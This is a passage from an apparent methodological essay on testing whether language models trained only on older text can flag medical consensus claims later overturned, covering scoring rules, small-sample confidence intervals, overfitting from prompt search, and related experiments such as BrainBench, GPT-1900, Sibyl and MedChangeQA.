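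Small models can do this too. *Matching domain experts by training from scratch on domain knowledge* (Luo, Sun and Love, 2024) reports that a model with only 124 million parameters, trained on 1.3 billion tokens of neuroscience papers from 2002 to 2022, scored 63% on the same test, about the same as the experts. Because its training papers ended before the test abstracts appeared, it was in effect a small date-limited model. It reached that score only with a vocabulary built from neuroscience text, which split technical terms into fewer pieces.

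These results don't show that the models reason like scientists. *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) reports that models trained on neuroscience text written backwards also matched or beat the experts. The method measures which result better fits the patterns of the literature. This is a problem for the consensus test, though it wasn't for the neuroscience test, because the literature repeats the consensus and a model will nearly always assign a higher probability to a sentence that agrees with it.

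A partial remedy is to measure how far the evidence moves the model:

shift = ln [P(against, with evidence) / P(for, with evidence)] − ln [P(against, without) / P(for, without)]

Here "for" is the sentence that states the consensus and "against" is its opposite. Suppose a model finds the consensus sentence eight times as probable as its opposite without the evidence, and twice as probable with it. The shift is ln(1/2) − ln(1/8), or about 1.39, so the evidence made the odds against the consensus four times as high. The tester then ranks the claims by their shifts. Using the shift also cancels much of the effect of wording, since a sentence with "not" in it may be less probable for reasons unrelated to medicine. But the shift leaves out any doubt the model had already formed from its training text, so the tester should report the unadjusted ranking as well.

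Both sentences should be short, in the language of the period, and almost identical. In *Chronologic*, some modern models did worse than guessing on longer answers because they assigned modern prose a higher probability than the real historical text.

| Method | What it measures | What to score it against | Small vintage model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of standing in twenty years | Forecasting | Expert opinion at the end of the period | Poor, because the numbers may be arbitrary |
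| Grade for the evidence | Noticing | Grades from readers who don't know the outcome | Poor |
| Ranking by doubtfulness | Relative doubt | Whether reversals rank above controls | Possible, in pairs |
| Two opposed sentences | Fit with the literature and the evidence | Whether reversals rank above controls | Best |

For a model like ChronoGPT or talkie, comparing opposed sentences seems to be the best main measure. A stronger model should give probabilities, with a separate grade for the evidence. The ministry needs to know both whether a claim is likely to be overturned and whether anyone has good reason to believe it.

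### Scoring flags and probabilities

The two basic measures for flags are:

- hit rate = reversals flagged / all reversals
- false-alarm rate = controls flagged / all controls

The tester needs both, since a model that flags nothing has a perfect false-alarm rate.

For probabilities, the tester can use the Brier score from the previous section, which as a formula is:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − y)²

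N is the number of claims, p is the stated probability that a claim will be reversed, and y is 1 if it was reversed and 0 if it was not. A model that gives a claim a 30% chance of being reversed scores 0.09 if the claim is not reversed and 0.49 if it is.

Brier scores from sets of claims with different reversal rates are not directly comparable. A model that assigns every claim a reversal probability equal to the set's overall reversal rate, b, gets an average score of b(1 − b). That is 0.25 if half the claims were reversed, but 0.09 if one in ten were. A score of 0.09 would therefore be excellent on an equal mix of reversals and controls, but unremarkable on a representative list with a one-in-ten reversal rate.

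Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often things happen. If a model gives each of a set of claims a 20% chance of being reversed, about 20% of them should be. A well-calibrated model can still be useless. In an example from Paleka and colleagues, 100 cardinals are candidates for pope. A forecaster who gives each of them a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated. Another gives 10% to each of five favourites, one of whom wins, and 0.5% to everyone else. The second forecaster is less well calibrated but more informative, and has the better Brier score (about 0.0085 against 0.0099). Giving every medical claim a 10% chance of reversal would be like the first forecast.

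Paleka and colleagues recommend also reporting the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability the model gave to what happened. This score penalizes confident mistakes much more severely. They add that wrong labels can distort it and reward a model for avoiding extreme answers. This is another reason to leave disputed cases out of the main score.

Even a faint leak can greatly improve a Brier score. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) models a leak as pulling a forecast part of the way towards the outcome. If the leak pulls the forecast halfway, the score improves by 75% of the improvement that full knowledge would give. For example, a clean model might give a claim a 20% chance of falling. If the claim falls, the squared error is 0.64. A leak that raised the forecast to 60% would cut the error to 0.16. The gain is largest for outcomes that surprised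 people at the time, as most consensus reversals did. For a control claim that held up, the same 20% forecast has an error of only 0.04, so a leak can improve the score very little.

### A worked example

Suppose 10 claims in a set of 100 were later reversed. A model flags 7 of those 10 and 9 of the other 90. Its hit rate is 70% and its false-alarm rate is 10%, although ten reversals are too few to measure the hit rate precisely. Of its 16 flags, 7 (44%) are right.

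As in the earlier example, this share depends on how often consensuses fall. If h is the hit rate, f the false-alarm rate and b the share of claims that are later reversed, then

share of flags that are right = hb / (hb + f(1 − b))

| Share of claims later reversed | Correct flags per 1,000 claims | False alarms per 1,000 claims | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 350 | 50 | 87.5% |
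| 10% | 70 | 90 | 44% |
| 2% | 14 | 98 | 12.5% |

The model performs equally well in all three rows. If only 2% of claims are ever reversed, seven out of eight of its flags are false alarms, because sound claims vastly outnumber those that will be reversed. Even then, a flagged claim is about six times as likely to be reversed as a claim picked at random. That could justify reviewing the evidence, which is fairly cheap, but not withdrawing a treatment.

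The absence of a flag is also evidence that a claim will hold up. Of the 100 claims in the set, the model left 84 unflagged, and 3 of those were later reversed, a rate of under 4% compared with 10% overall.

### Comparing the model with simple rules

Paleka and colleagues argue that forecasting tests should measure how much a model improves on the human crowd. Zhang and Stadie do this by subtracting the model's Brier score from the crowd's. No crowd forecast exists for most old medical claims, so the tester needs other baselines.

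The table applies some simple rules to the same 100 claims. The figures for the evidence rule and the dissenters are invented for illustration.

| Who decides | Reversals flagged (of 10) | Controls flagged (of 90) | Share of flags that are right | All verdicts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model | 7 | 9 | 44% | 88% |
| Always trust the consensus | 0 | 0 | No flags | 90% |
| Flag claims without a randomised trial | 6 | 36 | 14% | 60% |
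| Flag what prominent dissenters attacked | 5 | 15 | 25% | 80% |
| A contrarian who flags 70% at random | 7 | 63 | 10% | 34% |

Always trusting the consensus gives the right verdict on 90 of the 100 claims, while the model gets 88 right. Overall accuracy is therefore a bad measure, since it makes a model that raises useful objections look worse than one that never objects.

Probabilities are a better basis for this comparison, but they have to be well calibrated. Giving every claim a 10% chance of reversal scores 0.09. If the model gave its flagged claims 44% and the rest 4%, it would score about 0.07, which is clearly better. If it gave the same flagged claims 90% and the rest 5%, it would score about 0.10, which is no better than never doubting the experts.

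Comparing the model with the **evidence-quality rule**, which flags claims that have no randomised trial behind them, shows whether the model does more than notice missing trials. Earlier figures from cardiology suggest that the rule has some predictive value, but it also flags a large share of current medicine. The cases where the model and the rule disagree are the most informative. If the model flags a claim that has trials behind it, and the claim is later overturned, the model may have spotted a flaw in those trials.

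Comparing the model with **the dissenters of the time** shows whether it is merely repeating published critics. The tester has to define a prominent dissenter in advance, for example as someone who published an objection in a major journal in the five years before the cutoff. This baseline works best on a full list of claims. In a set chosen by the procedure described earlier, every control has a published objection, so a rule that flagged any claim with a critic would flag all the controls. The tester could instead count the objections to each claim, or look separately at claims that nobody had attacked. A correct flag on an unattacked claim is the most impressive, because the model can't have copied it from a critic.

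The last row of the table shows why a habitual contrarian scores well without controls. The contrarian flags 70% of claims at random and so catches about seven of the ten reversals, as many as the model. The two would be indistinguishable on a list of famous mistakes. Adding controls separates them, because the model's hit rate is 60 percentage points higher than its false-alarm rate, while the contrarian's two rates are the same. Only 10% of the contrarian's flags are right, which is the share anyone would get by picking claims at random.

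## Judging what a score from a few old cases can show

The model in the worked example caught seven of ten reversals, a hit rate of 70%. Its true hit rate, the share it would catch over an endless supply of similar cases, could be very different. The Clopper-Pearson exact method gives a 95% interval of about 35% to 93%. Intervals calculated this way contain the true value in at least 95% of repeated tests.

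Many published error bars for language models instead use a bell-curve approximation, which the central limit theorem justifies for large samples. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tried it on simulated tests with 3 to 100 questions. Even with 100 questions, its 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. If a model gets ten out of ten, the approximation gives an interval of zero width, as if the result were certain. Bowyer and colleagues prefer either the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one that starts by treating every hit rate as equally likely. For seven out of ten, both run from about 40% to 89%. They are narrower than the exact interval, but still too wide to distinguish a model that misses most reversals from one that catches nearly all of them.

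The controls have the same problem. Suppose the model raises no false alarms in twenty controls. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, give the exact upper limit for an event that nobody has observed in n trials:

upper limit = 1 − α^(1/n)

With α set at 0.05 for a one-sided 95% limit, the false-alarm rate could still be as high as 13.9% after twenty controls with no false alarms. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to judging the harms of treatments, gives 3/n as a shortcut for this limit in samples above 30. If one consensus in ten falls, a model with a 70% hit rate and a 13.9% false-alarm rate would raise 70 correct flags and about 125 false alarms per 1,000 claims. Almost two in three of a model's flags could therefore be wrong even if it made no errors on the twenty controls.

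The table shows how this improves with more cases, assuming equal numbers of reversals and controls, a measured hit rate of 70% and no false alarms. The last column is deliberately pessimistic because it combines the lowest hit rate with the highest false-alarm rate.

| Cases of each kind | 95% interval for the hit rate | Upper limit for the false-alarm rate | Share of flags that are right, at worst, if one consensus in ten falls |
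|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35–93% | 26% | 13% |
| 20 | 46–88% | 14% | 27% |
| 50 | 55–82% | 6% | 51% |
| 100 | 60–79% | 3% | 69% |
| 200 | 63–76% | 1.5% | 82% |

A small test can still show that a model distinguishes reversals from controls better than chance. Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if the flags fell on the cases at random. For a model that flags seven of ten reversals and none of twenty controls, that probability is about 6 in 100,000. For the model in the first section, which flagged six of ten reversals and one of ten controls, it is about 6 in 100, just above the usual 5% threshold.

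Comparing two models takes more cases. If one model catches seven of ten reversals and another catches four of a different ten, Fisher's test gives p = 0.37, so equally good models would often differ this much by chance. Even seven against two gives p = 0.07, which misses the usual 0.05 threshold. Bowyer and colleagues warn that the test is too cautious with small samples, and their Bayesian method gives about a 90% chance that the first model is better when the scores are seven and four. An official who had to choose could reasonably pick the first model on that evidence, but a researcher could not claim to have shown a difference. If the true rates were 70% and 40%, the tester would need nearly 50 reversals per model for an 80% chance of detecting the difference with Fisher's test.

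Giving both models the same cases helps, because some of the luck in the choice of cases cancels out. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives an example where this cuts the variance of the difference by a third. Ten cases are still too few. A three-case lead is strongest when the first model caught everything the second caught and three more, and even then a paired test on those three gives p = 0.25.

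### Related cases count for less

These calculations assume that the cases are independent, but many reversals share a cause. Several vitamin supplements seemed beneficial because people who took them were healthier, but randomised trials then found no benefit. A model that identifies the weakness in one of these cases will probably identify it in the others, so five of them provide less evidence than five unrelated cases. *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research* explains that epidemiologists have the same problem with animals from one farm or people from one household.

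*Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* gives the usual correction, called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + ρ(m − 1)

Here m is the number of cases in each group and ρ is the correlation between results within a group. Suppose a tester has fifty reversals in ten groups of five, with a correlation of 0.5. The design effect is 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3, so the fifty cases give about as much information as 50/3, or about seventeen, independent cases. With a 70% hit rate, the interval widens from 55–82% to about 44–90%.

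Nobody seems to have measured the correlation for medical reversals. In education research it is usually between 0 and 0.20, and at 0.20 the fifty cases would count as about 28 independent ones. Claims that share a flaw in their evidence are probably more alike than students who share a seminar, so 0.5 may be a reasonable guess.

The effect can be large in tests of language models. Miller examined a reading test with several questions about each passage. Allowing for the grouping roughly tripled the standard error, from 0.44 points to 1.34, so the test was only as precise as one with about a ninth as many independent questions. Bowyer and colleagues found that Miller's correction gives intervals that are too narrow when the sample is small. They recommend a Bayesian model that estimates the correlation along with the hit rate. A simpler precaution is to use only one case from each group.

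Cases from one period can also be related. In the years after 1999, large trials overturned a series of beliefs that rested on observational studies. A model that predicted the reversal of every such belief would do very well with a 1999 cutoff, but perhaps badly with a 1930 one. Paleka and colleagues describe the same problem in forecasting, where many questions about 2025 depended on who won the 2024 US election. A forecaster who assumed one winner had a good chance of ranking first. If many models take the test, the top one may have made a lucky assumption of this kind, and its score will then overstate its ability. Paleka and colleagues recommend using several test periods, each with its own starting date.

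Asking a model the same question many times doesn't add cases, so a tester who collects 100 answers on each of ten reversals still has only ten cases. Repetition does reduce the noise from the model's random choice of words, which can be considerable. *evalci* (2026), a paper on software for analysing test scores, warns that one model's scores on two runs can differ by more than the reported gap between two models. In one of Miller's examples, two answers per question instead of one cut the variance by a third, and four cut it by half, but no number of answers could cut it by more than two thirds. Reading the model's probabilities directly, as in the comparison of opposed sentences, achieves the full reduction without repeated questions. The rest of the variance comes from the choice of cases.

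### How trying many versions uses up the cases

A model that flags claims by tossing a coin has a 17% chance of catching at least seven of ten reversals and a 17% chance of raising no more than three false alarms in ten controls. It will do both about 3% of the time. A tester who sees this result on the first attempt has some reason to be impressed. If the tester tries fifty prompts and each amounts to a new set of coin tosses, there is a 78% chance that at least one does this well. Real prompts give overlapping answers, so the true figure would be lower. But the tester can also vary the cutoff and the model. Ten prompts, five cutoffs and four models make 200 combinations, of which about six would reach this score by luck.

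Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how much freedom such choices give a researcher. They repeated 37 text-labelling tasks from social science with 18 models and several wordings of each prompt, then tested 2,361 hypotheses on the labels. Where there was no real effect, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a statistically significant one for 94.4% of the hypotheses. Where there was a real effect, at least one combination hid it in 98.1% of cases. Even without any intent to mislead, a reasonable choice of model and prompt led to a false conclusion about 31% of the time with the best models and half the time with small ones. Labelling texts is a different task from judging a consensus, but the tester faces the same choices, and most vintage models are small.

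Finance shows what happens when people then rely on the best version. Bailey, Ger and colleagues (2014) point out in *Statistical Overfitting and Backtest Performance* that a computer can try millions or billions of variants of a trading strategy on the same history, and that the winner often does very poorly on new data. LeCompte's *In-sample vs. Out-of-sample Performance of 888 Trading Strategies* summarises a study in which results on past data explained only 1–2% of the variation in later performance, though the later period lasted about nine months, short enough for luck to matter a lot. Alpha Architect's *Quantifying Backtest Overfitting in Alternative Beta Strategies* reports that the Sharpe ratios (return relative to risk) of 215 strategies promoted by investment banks fell by a median of 73% between the backtest and live use. Competition from other traders may explain part of that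 fall. Old medical cases have no equivalent, so these figures probably exaggerate the danger for the consensus test.

To avoid this, the tester should try different versions only on the practice cases, run the final cases once with one prompt, and report every combination tried. If the tester must run several versions on the final cases, the threshold for a significant result has to be stricter. With twenty versions, the simplest correction lowers the threshold from 5% to 0.25%.

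Publishing the final set also makes its cases less reliable for testing later models. The maker of the next vintage model can choose the training settings that give the best score on those cases, even if no later text enters the training data. Keeping some cases unpublished for later models would be sensible.

### Four ways to get more cases

**Small reversals from trial reviews** are the easiest to collect. The catalogue by Herrera-Perez and colleagues has 209 reversals that a later systematic review confirmed. If these cases were independent, a measured hit rate of 70% would have a margin of error of about six percentage points. Most concern whether one treatment helps one group of patients, so they are much closer to the ministry's question about a standard treatment than to continental drift, where geologists had to give up their picture of the whole Earth. The main drawback is that some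 of these practices had only weak expert support. A model could also do well on these cases by noticing that trials were small, without being able to question a theory.

**Replication results** come from projects in which researchers repeat published experiments. The best known, by the Open Science Collaboration in 2015, repeated 100 psychology studies. Statistically significant results appeared in 97% of the original studies but only 36% of the repeats. The researchers fixed their methods in advance and published successes and failures alike, so the project supplies both kinds of case without hand-picking. The original studies date from 2008, which the yearly models cover. But a single finding is not a consensus, and many psychologists had never believed some of these. Predicting the results correctly would show that a model can spot a fragile study, perhaps from its small sample or a result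 that barely reached significance, but an expert consensus usually has many studies behind it, and they may all share a flaw that is invisible in any one of them.

**Testing one case at many cutoffs**, as in the ulcer example, stays closest to the original question. The subject is the same each time, so differences in difficulty between subjects don't affect the comparison. But the extra cutoffs add very little to the sample. If the answers at five cutoffs had a correlation of 0.8, the design effect would be 4.2, and the five answers would give about as much information as 1.2 independent cases. Miller's data include a milder example, a test that puts the same 250 mathematics problems in ten languages. Its 2,500 questions gave only about as much information as 700 independent ones.

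In **forward tests**, the system judges disputes that are still open and is scored once they are settled. Paleka and colleagues call this the gold standard for forecasting. Nobody knows the answer yet, so it can't leak or influence the wording of the questions, even if the system has access to the web.

The wait could be shorter than a decade if the tester picks established practices that large trials are already testing. The review by Prasad and colleagues found 146 reversals in ten years of one journal. At that rate, the journal would supply fifty in about three and a half years. But these practices are already in doubt, so the test would provide less evidence about AI judgment on a consensus that nobody has thought to question, where useful dissent would be most valuable.

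Forward tests can also be too small. FutureSearch reports that its system forecast the finances of every company in the S&P 500 in August 2025, and that a hypothetical portfolio based on those forecasts returned 26.6% by May 2026, against 16.9% for the index. The test covers hundreds of companies but only one nine-month period, so a single market trend could explain much of the result. The forecasts run for five years or more, and most have yet to be tested.

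Lopez-Lira and colleagues prove that a few recent cases can't be used to check a larger score from cases the model may remember, because in a small sample real skill and undetected memory look the same. Suppose a modern model gets 80% right on old claims and six out of ten on new ones. The 95% confidence interval for the new ones runs from 26% to 88%. The true figure could be 80%, meaning memory had not helped, or 50%, meaning the model was guessing.

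A reasonable plan would base the main score on the trial reviews, run the famous cases at several cutoff dates to see how a model's confidence in the consensus changes, and run a forward test on the system the ministry wants to use. Replication results seem most useful as practice cases.

### Does the result carry over to a present-day system?

Even a precise score is a measurement of the model that took the test. There are at least four reasons to doubt that it can be used to learn anything about the system advising the ministry.

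A small model such as ChronoGPT is less capable than current systems, so a current system might succeed where it fails. A success may not carry over either, because developers tune modern systems heavily, which could have raised or lowered their tendency to agree with authority.

The best reply to this objection is to test vintage models of several sizes and see whether the gap between hit rate and false-alarm rate grows with ability. Researchers can also give the latest of the yearly models and a current system the same recent claims from after both cutoffs, and check whether they doubt the same ones. These tests would reduce the extrapolation from vintage models to modern systems, but it would still be large. FutureSearch won't assume that its benchmark scores carry over to its company forecasts, which cover a different subject and much longer periods. The objection seems mostly right to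 me for a hit rate measured on a small vintage model, and nobody should quote that number for a modern system.

A second objection is that the test may validate a method of asking rather than a model. This is more a change of aim than a defect, and the "lab" that Finnveden proposed has the same aim. Comparisons between prompts also tend to be more reliable than absolute scores, because a weakness that affects both prompts equally cancels out. In his essay for Forethought, Finnveden adds the condition that people should be able to understand the lessons. A researcher can test a lesson such as "Arguments from analogy tend to work poorly" on a stronger model and find reasons for or against it. A 100,000-word prompt that works for reasons nobody understands may stop working on the next model.

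How well a method works can still depend on the model's ability. Comparing opposed sentences suits small models partly because they are bad at answering questions, and a strong model may do better if it is allowed to reason at length. Asking for objections might help a model that rarely thinks of any, but lead one that already thinks of many to flag everything. There is some reason to trust a method if it helps models of every size tested and then helps a current system on recent cases.

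The third objection is that every reversal in the set is an error that people eventually recognised. If a consensus in the set is wrong in a way that nobody has discovered, it is classed as a control, and a model that detects the error is scored as raising a false alarm. The test therefore can't measure how well a model detects errors that human experts can't, although people may want an AI system's help most with those errors.

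Human experts have the same limitation, since their track records also contain only settled questions. The tester can look for a trend by comparing reversals that took five years to recognise with those that took forty, or those with simple, decisive evidence with those that needed a new theory. If the hit rate holds up as the cases get harder, there is some reason to expect it to hold for slightly harder ones. Splitting fifty reversals into three groups leaves about seventeen in each, so only a steep trend would show. The objection matters less to the ministry, because a trial can eventually settle whether a treatment works. For a dissent that no foreseeable evidence could settle, a good score on old cases should count for very little, and asking the system what observation would change its judgment would be more useful.

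Finally, a model trained to pass the test may learn to overestimate the chance that any consensus will be overturned. In a test with equal numbers of reversals and controls, half of the consensuses are overturned. If a model learns that rate and applies it where the true rate is one in ten, its odds against every consensus will be nine times too high. It will give a 50% chance of reversal when the chance should be 10%, and 90% when it should be 50%. Developers can get the same result without training a model for the test, by building many models and keeping the one with the most hits.

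Training on a realistic share of controls, with a penalty for overconfident probabilities, should reduce this. But Paleka and colleagues point out that a model that learns how earlier cases ended has received information about later ones. If it learns that hormone therapy failed in 2002, it has a strong hint, which a judge in 1999 didn't have, about other treatments that rested on similar studies. Putting the cases in date order removes that problem but mostly teaches the model to predict over short periods. It is safer to keep the test cases out of training altogether. A tester who doesn't know how a model was trained can add some claims that nobody seriously doubts, such as the circulation of the blood, and see whether the model flags those too.

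### What a pass or a failure would justify

Suppose a date-limited model is tested on 50 unrelated reversals and 50 controls, none of them used before. Suppose it flags 35 of the reversals and five of the controls, and does better than a rule that flags any consensus without a randomised trial behind it. That would be good evidence that a model can find weaknesses in a consensus from the writing of its time. It would justify trying the same method on a current system and recording the answers for a forward test.

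How much a flag should change the ministry's mind depends on whether the system's record on old cases carries over to current claims. If it carries over completely and one consensus in ten is unsound, a flagged claim has a 44% chance of being unsound, as in the worked example. If the ministry thinks there is only an even chance that the record carries over, and expects the system otherwise to flag a tenth of all claims whether or not they are sound, the expected hit rate falls to 40% and the chance that a flagged claim is unsound falls to 31%. With a one-in-five chance of carrying over, a flagged claim has a 20% chance of being unsound. That is still above the 10% chance for any claim, so the ministry would have a reason to review the evidence or pay for a trial, but not to withdraw a treatment.

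A failure is harder to interpret. A model that catches four of ten reversals could have a true hit rate of 74%, so a small test can't show that a model is bad either. A weak model may also fail because it did not understand the papers. To check for this, the tester should include some easy packets, such as one that pairs the claim that a drug saves lives with data showing more deaths on the drug than on a placebo. If the model accepts that claim, the tester can't use its other answers to assess its judgment of consensus.

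If vintage models of several sizes handle the easy packets but still can't separate fifty reversals from fifty controls, the result would more strongly suggest that models trained on a period's writing mostly repeat the period's opinions, and that making them larger hasn't yet helped. The ministry should then give its system's dissent no extra weight based on this test, though it could still read the system's reasons and check them.

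## What the experiments closest to this test have found

Nobody appears to have run the whole test, but researchers have measured several of the abilities it depends on. Some have tried to get models to rediscover or predict scientific findings. Others have tested whether models judge medical evidence for themselves or repeat what experts concluded. The medical experiments are closer to the ministry's problem, although they used present-day models whose training data may have included the outcomes.

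### Rediscovering relativity

*Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) describes the requirements for running the 1911 relativity challenge from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. The developer removes general relativity from the training text and supplies only earlier observations and some consistency requirements. The test is whether the system invents principles like Einstein's. *The Einstein Test* (2025) proposes a more general version and uses special relativity, with a 1905 cutoff, as its example. The system can retrain itself on the old material during the challenge and passes if its ideas are formally equivalent to the theory or include it.

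*The Einstein Test* warns that the question must not hint at the answer, but such hints are hard to avoid. One of the tasks it suggests appears to be explaining time dilation, the slowing of moving clocks. Nobody had observed this effect in 1905. It is a consequence of special relativity, so a system given this task would already have part of the answer.

Most attempts at challenges of this kind have failed, according to the *Nature* report mentioned in the first section. One attempt with published details is GPT-1900, a small vintage model listed earlier, which Michael Hla built for his Machina Mirabilis project. According to the model card for one version, *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, Hla trained the base model on 22 billion tokens of old text, trained it further on physics texts, and then tuned it on examples of physics answers. In the last stage he used reinforcement learning, in which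 a model writes answers and training makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. The questions in this stage described experimental results that conflicted with the physics of the time.

This version scored 0.58 on Hla's own set of physics problems. The card gives no scale, so the score is mainly useful for comparing versions. It is also probably too high, because Hla kept the copy from the training step where it peaked. The card now lists version 11 as the recommended one, so he tried many versions. Hla considers the model too small for real reasoning, which is consistent with its doing no better than guessing on the harder school science questions.

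The questions also contained large hints, including evidence such as the photoelectric effect (light knocking electrons out of metal), the light that hot objects give off, and radioactive decay. The model had to explain why nineteenth-century physics failed, but not decide whether it had failed or which of the many puzzles of 1900 mattered. In a lecture that year, the physicist Lord Kelvin named two problems that worried him. Experiments had not detected the Earth's motion through the ether, and gases did not store heat as theory predicted. Neither is among the card's three examples, which are natural choices for someone who knows how physics developed after 1900.

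The lack of controls is a more serious gap for the consensus test. By 1900 astronomers knew that both Mercury and the Moon strayed slightly from the paths that Newton's law of gravity predicted. Explaining Mercury's orbit required general relativity. The Moon's irregularities came mostly from small changes in the speed of the Earth's rotation, which astronomers were using as their clock, so Newton's law did not need to change. A model that rejects Newton's law in both cases has learned that anomalies overturn theories, a habit that Hla's last training stage would encourage. Anyone testing GPT-1900 should include pairs like this one and also run the version from before the reinforcement learning.

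*Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* also suggests testing AI systems in artificial worlds with hidden laws. Nobody has written about those worlds, so the answers can't leak into the training data. If a system found simple theories there and rediscovered old ones, but made no comparable advance in the real world, the paper argues that the obstacle might lie partly in physics, because the theories that remain may be too complex or too hard to test.

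A tester could adapt this idea by inventing a small research literature in which the experts are wrong and giving it to a current system. That would prevent leakage, but the tester would have to plant the flaw in the evidence, and a planted flaw is probably easier to find than a real one.

### Predicting later findings

Predicting a single result is easier than inventing a theory, and easier to score. In 2026, a system called Sibyl, built on Anthropic's Claude models, made 60 such predictions in astrophysics. It used a set of 14,400 papers, split at the end of 2014. Its task was to find untested connections that followed from the results in the earlier papers. Claude then checked the predictions against the later papers. One prediction was that X-rays from a certain type of double star lag behind star formation by 30 to 60 million years.

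Later papers confirmed 11 of the 60 predictions and refuted or weakened four. Another 22 were only partly testable, and nobody had tested the remaining 23. An audit found that four of the 11 confirmed predictions drew on papers published after the cutoff. Without those four, the confirmation rate falls from 18% to 12.5% (7 of 56).

This apparently modest drop matters more if one counts only the predictions with a clear outcome. A prediction could count as confirmed only if the later result went in the predicted direction, which a coin toss would get right about half the time. Luck alone would produce 11 or more successes out of 15 about 6% of the time, and 7 or more out of 11 about 27% of the time.

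The audit also couldn't remove what Claude had learned in training, which included astronomy from after 2014. An astrophysicist approved the predictions before scoring, and in 2026 could hardly avoid knowing some of the later results. Telling Claude to ignore later results would probably not have helped. In *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026), a study of financial backtesting, giving GPT-5 a past date reduced the share of answers in which it claimed prior knowledge from 39% to 1%, but its accuracy only fell from 76% to 75%.

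Sibyl's developer has not yet compared it with a human expert or with randomly paired findings, so it is hard to say whether 12.5% is a good result. Sibyl also looked for new connections between accepted findings, a task that did not require rejecting any of them. A version for the consensus test would use a date-limited model at every step to predict which accepted claims later papers would contradict.

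BrainBench, the 2024 test described earlier in which models picked out the real results of neuroscience studies, did compare models with neuroscientists, and the models scored higher. But their average score of about 81% is little evidence that they can predict reversals, because most new results probably agree with earlier ones. If four in five did, a model that always expected agreement would score 80%. A more relevant measure for the consensus test is accuracy on results that surprised the field. The neuroscientists' answers could help identify some of these, since on some abstracts most neuroscientists presumably chose the altered version. A model's accuracy on those abstracts would be a rough measure of how often it is right when experts are wrong, and calculating it would require no new data.

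### Noticing weak evidence

To flag a badly supported consensus, a model has to read studies critically. *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* (2025) tested this on 24 models with MedEvidence, a set of questions drawn from systematic reviews. The models had to reach a conclusion from the same studies the human reviewers used. Even the best models of the time failed to match the reviewers' conclusions in at least 37% of cases. The models had trouble with uncertain evidence and, unlike the reviewers, were not sceptical of studies with design flaws.

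The hormone therapy case requires this ability, because a model that took the large observational study at face value would have defended the consensus. Newer models may do better than those of early 2025, but existing vintage models are much weaker than both.

MedEvidence scores models against the reviewers' conclusions, so a model loses points for disagreeing even when it has a good reason. Reviews that their authors later revised could help separate good disagreement from bad. If date-limited models disagreed with the original conclusions more often in those reviews than in the ones that held up, their disagreement would show some foresight.

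The way a paper presents its results may also mislead models. *Caught in the Web of Words* (Yun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studied spin, which is wording that makes a trial's results look better than they are. It found that spin in cancer research abstracts influenced models more than it influenced human experts. The models could generally recognise spin, though, and the right prompt reduced its effect.

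This is a problem for the case files described earlier, which take their extracts from abstracts and closing summaries, where authors are especially likely to use spin. A useful check would be to run some cases with only the main numerical results, copied by a fixed rule, and see whether the model raises more flags. Yun and colleagues also used models that follow instructions well, whereas a small vintage model may not understand a request to look for spin.

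In Tayebi Arasteh's study, models graded clinical claims without seeing the evidence. The typical model chose the correct grade out of four 22% of the time, while an estimator based on its internal activity was right 47% of the time. This gap seems to suggest that models' internal activity contains more information about the evidence than their answers show.

The control experiments make this unlikely. A simple program that used only the words in each claim separated the grades better than the estimator, scoring 78.9 against 71.8. Adding the internal activity to the word counts did not improve the result for any of the 22 models. The estimator also worked best on the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, which would be odd if it were picking up medical judgment. Testers who read a model's internal activity in the consensus test should therefore always compare their results with those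 of a program that uses only the words.

The wording of the 395 overturned practices in this study gives away the outcome. Tayebi Arasteh describes each entry as a statement of the old belief, but the example in the paper includes more than that. It concerns lockable boxes for pesticides, which the World Health Organization supported as a way to reduce self-poisoning in farming areas. The entry also reports the trial in Sri Lanka that found no benefit, and its last sentence calls the result a reversal. A model could label that entry correctly without knowing any medicine. The entries are also longer than the claims from other sources, with a median of 130 words compared with 9 to 24. Anyone who wants to reuse them should reduce each one to a short statement of the old belief, such as "Lockable storage reduces pesticide poisoning", and write the controls in the same form.

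The paper's methods also mention a check of whether the estimator's reading of an overturned practice depends on the model's training cutoff, but the paper does not appear to report a result. The check could not have shown much, because the trials in the catalogue appeared by 2017 and all 22 models are newer. Running it on the yearly vintage models, with reworded claims, would be more useful.

### Medical verdicts that changed

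*Facts Fade Fast* (Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes, 2025) is one of several studies of what models do when medical knowledge changes. It uses 16,501 reviews by Cochrane, which updates many of its reviews as new evidence arrives. It turns each review into a question with one of three verdicts: supported, refuted, or not enough information. Of these questions, 1,535 had more than one review, and the verdict had changed for 512, which make up MedChangeQA. One is whether long-term antibiotics prevent repeated urinary infections in children. The 2011 review called for better studies, while the 2019 review found that antibiotics may help a little.

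Eight models answered the 512 questions from memory, and 32% to 41% of their answers matched the outdated verdict. Vladika and colleagues conclude that the models had memorised outdated knowledge. The percentages alone are weak evidence for this, because a model choosing at random among the three verdicts would match the outdated one a third of the time.

Their other evidence is more convincing. The models' explanations often referred to old reviews. In the public training text of one model, OLMo 2, older reviews appeared more often than newer ones because people had more time to write about them. If that is typical, a date-limited model will have been trained on much more text that accepts a consensus than text that questions it, even when the first good evidence against the consensus appeared well before the cutoff. If the model then fails to flag the consensus as doubtful, the cause may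 be the amount of old text rather than how the model weighs the evidence.

Most of these changes are not reversals of a consensus. The earlier verdict was most often "not enough information" (237 of the 512 questions), so there was no accepted claim to flag. But in 152 cases the earlier verdict was "supported", and a later review withdrew that support or rejected the claim. Another 1,023 questions kept the same verdict through at least one update, and those with a "supported" verdict could serve as controls.

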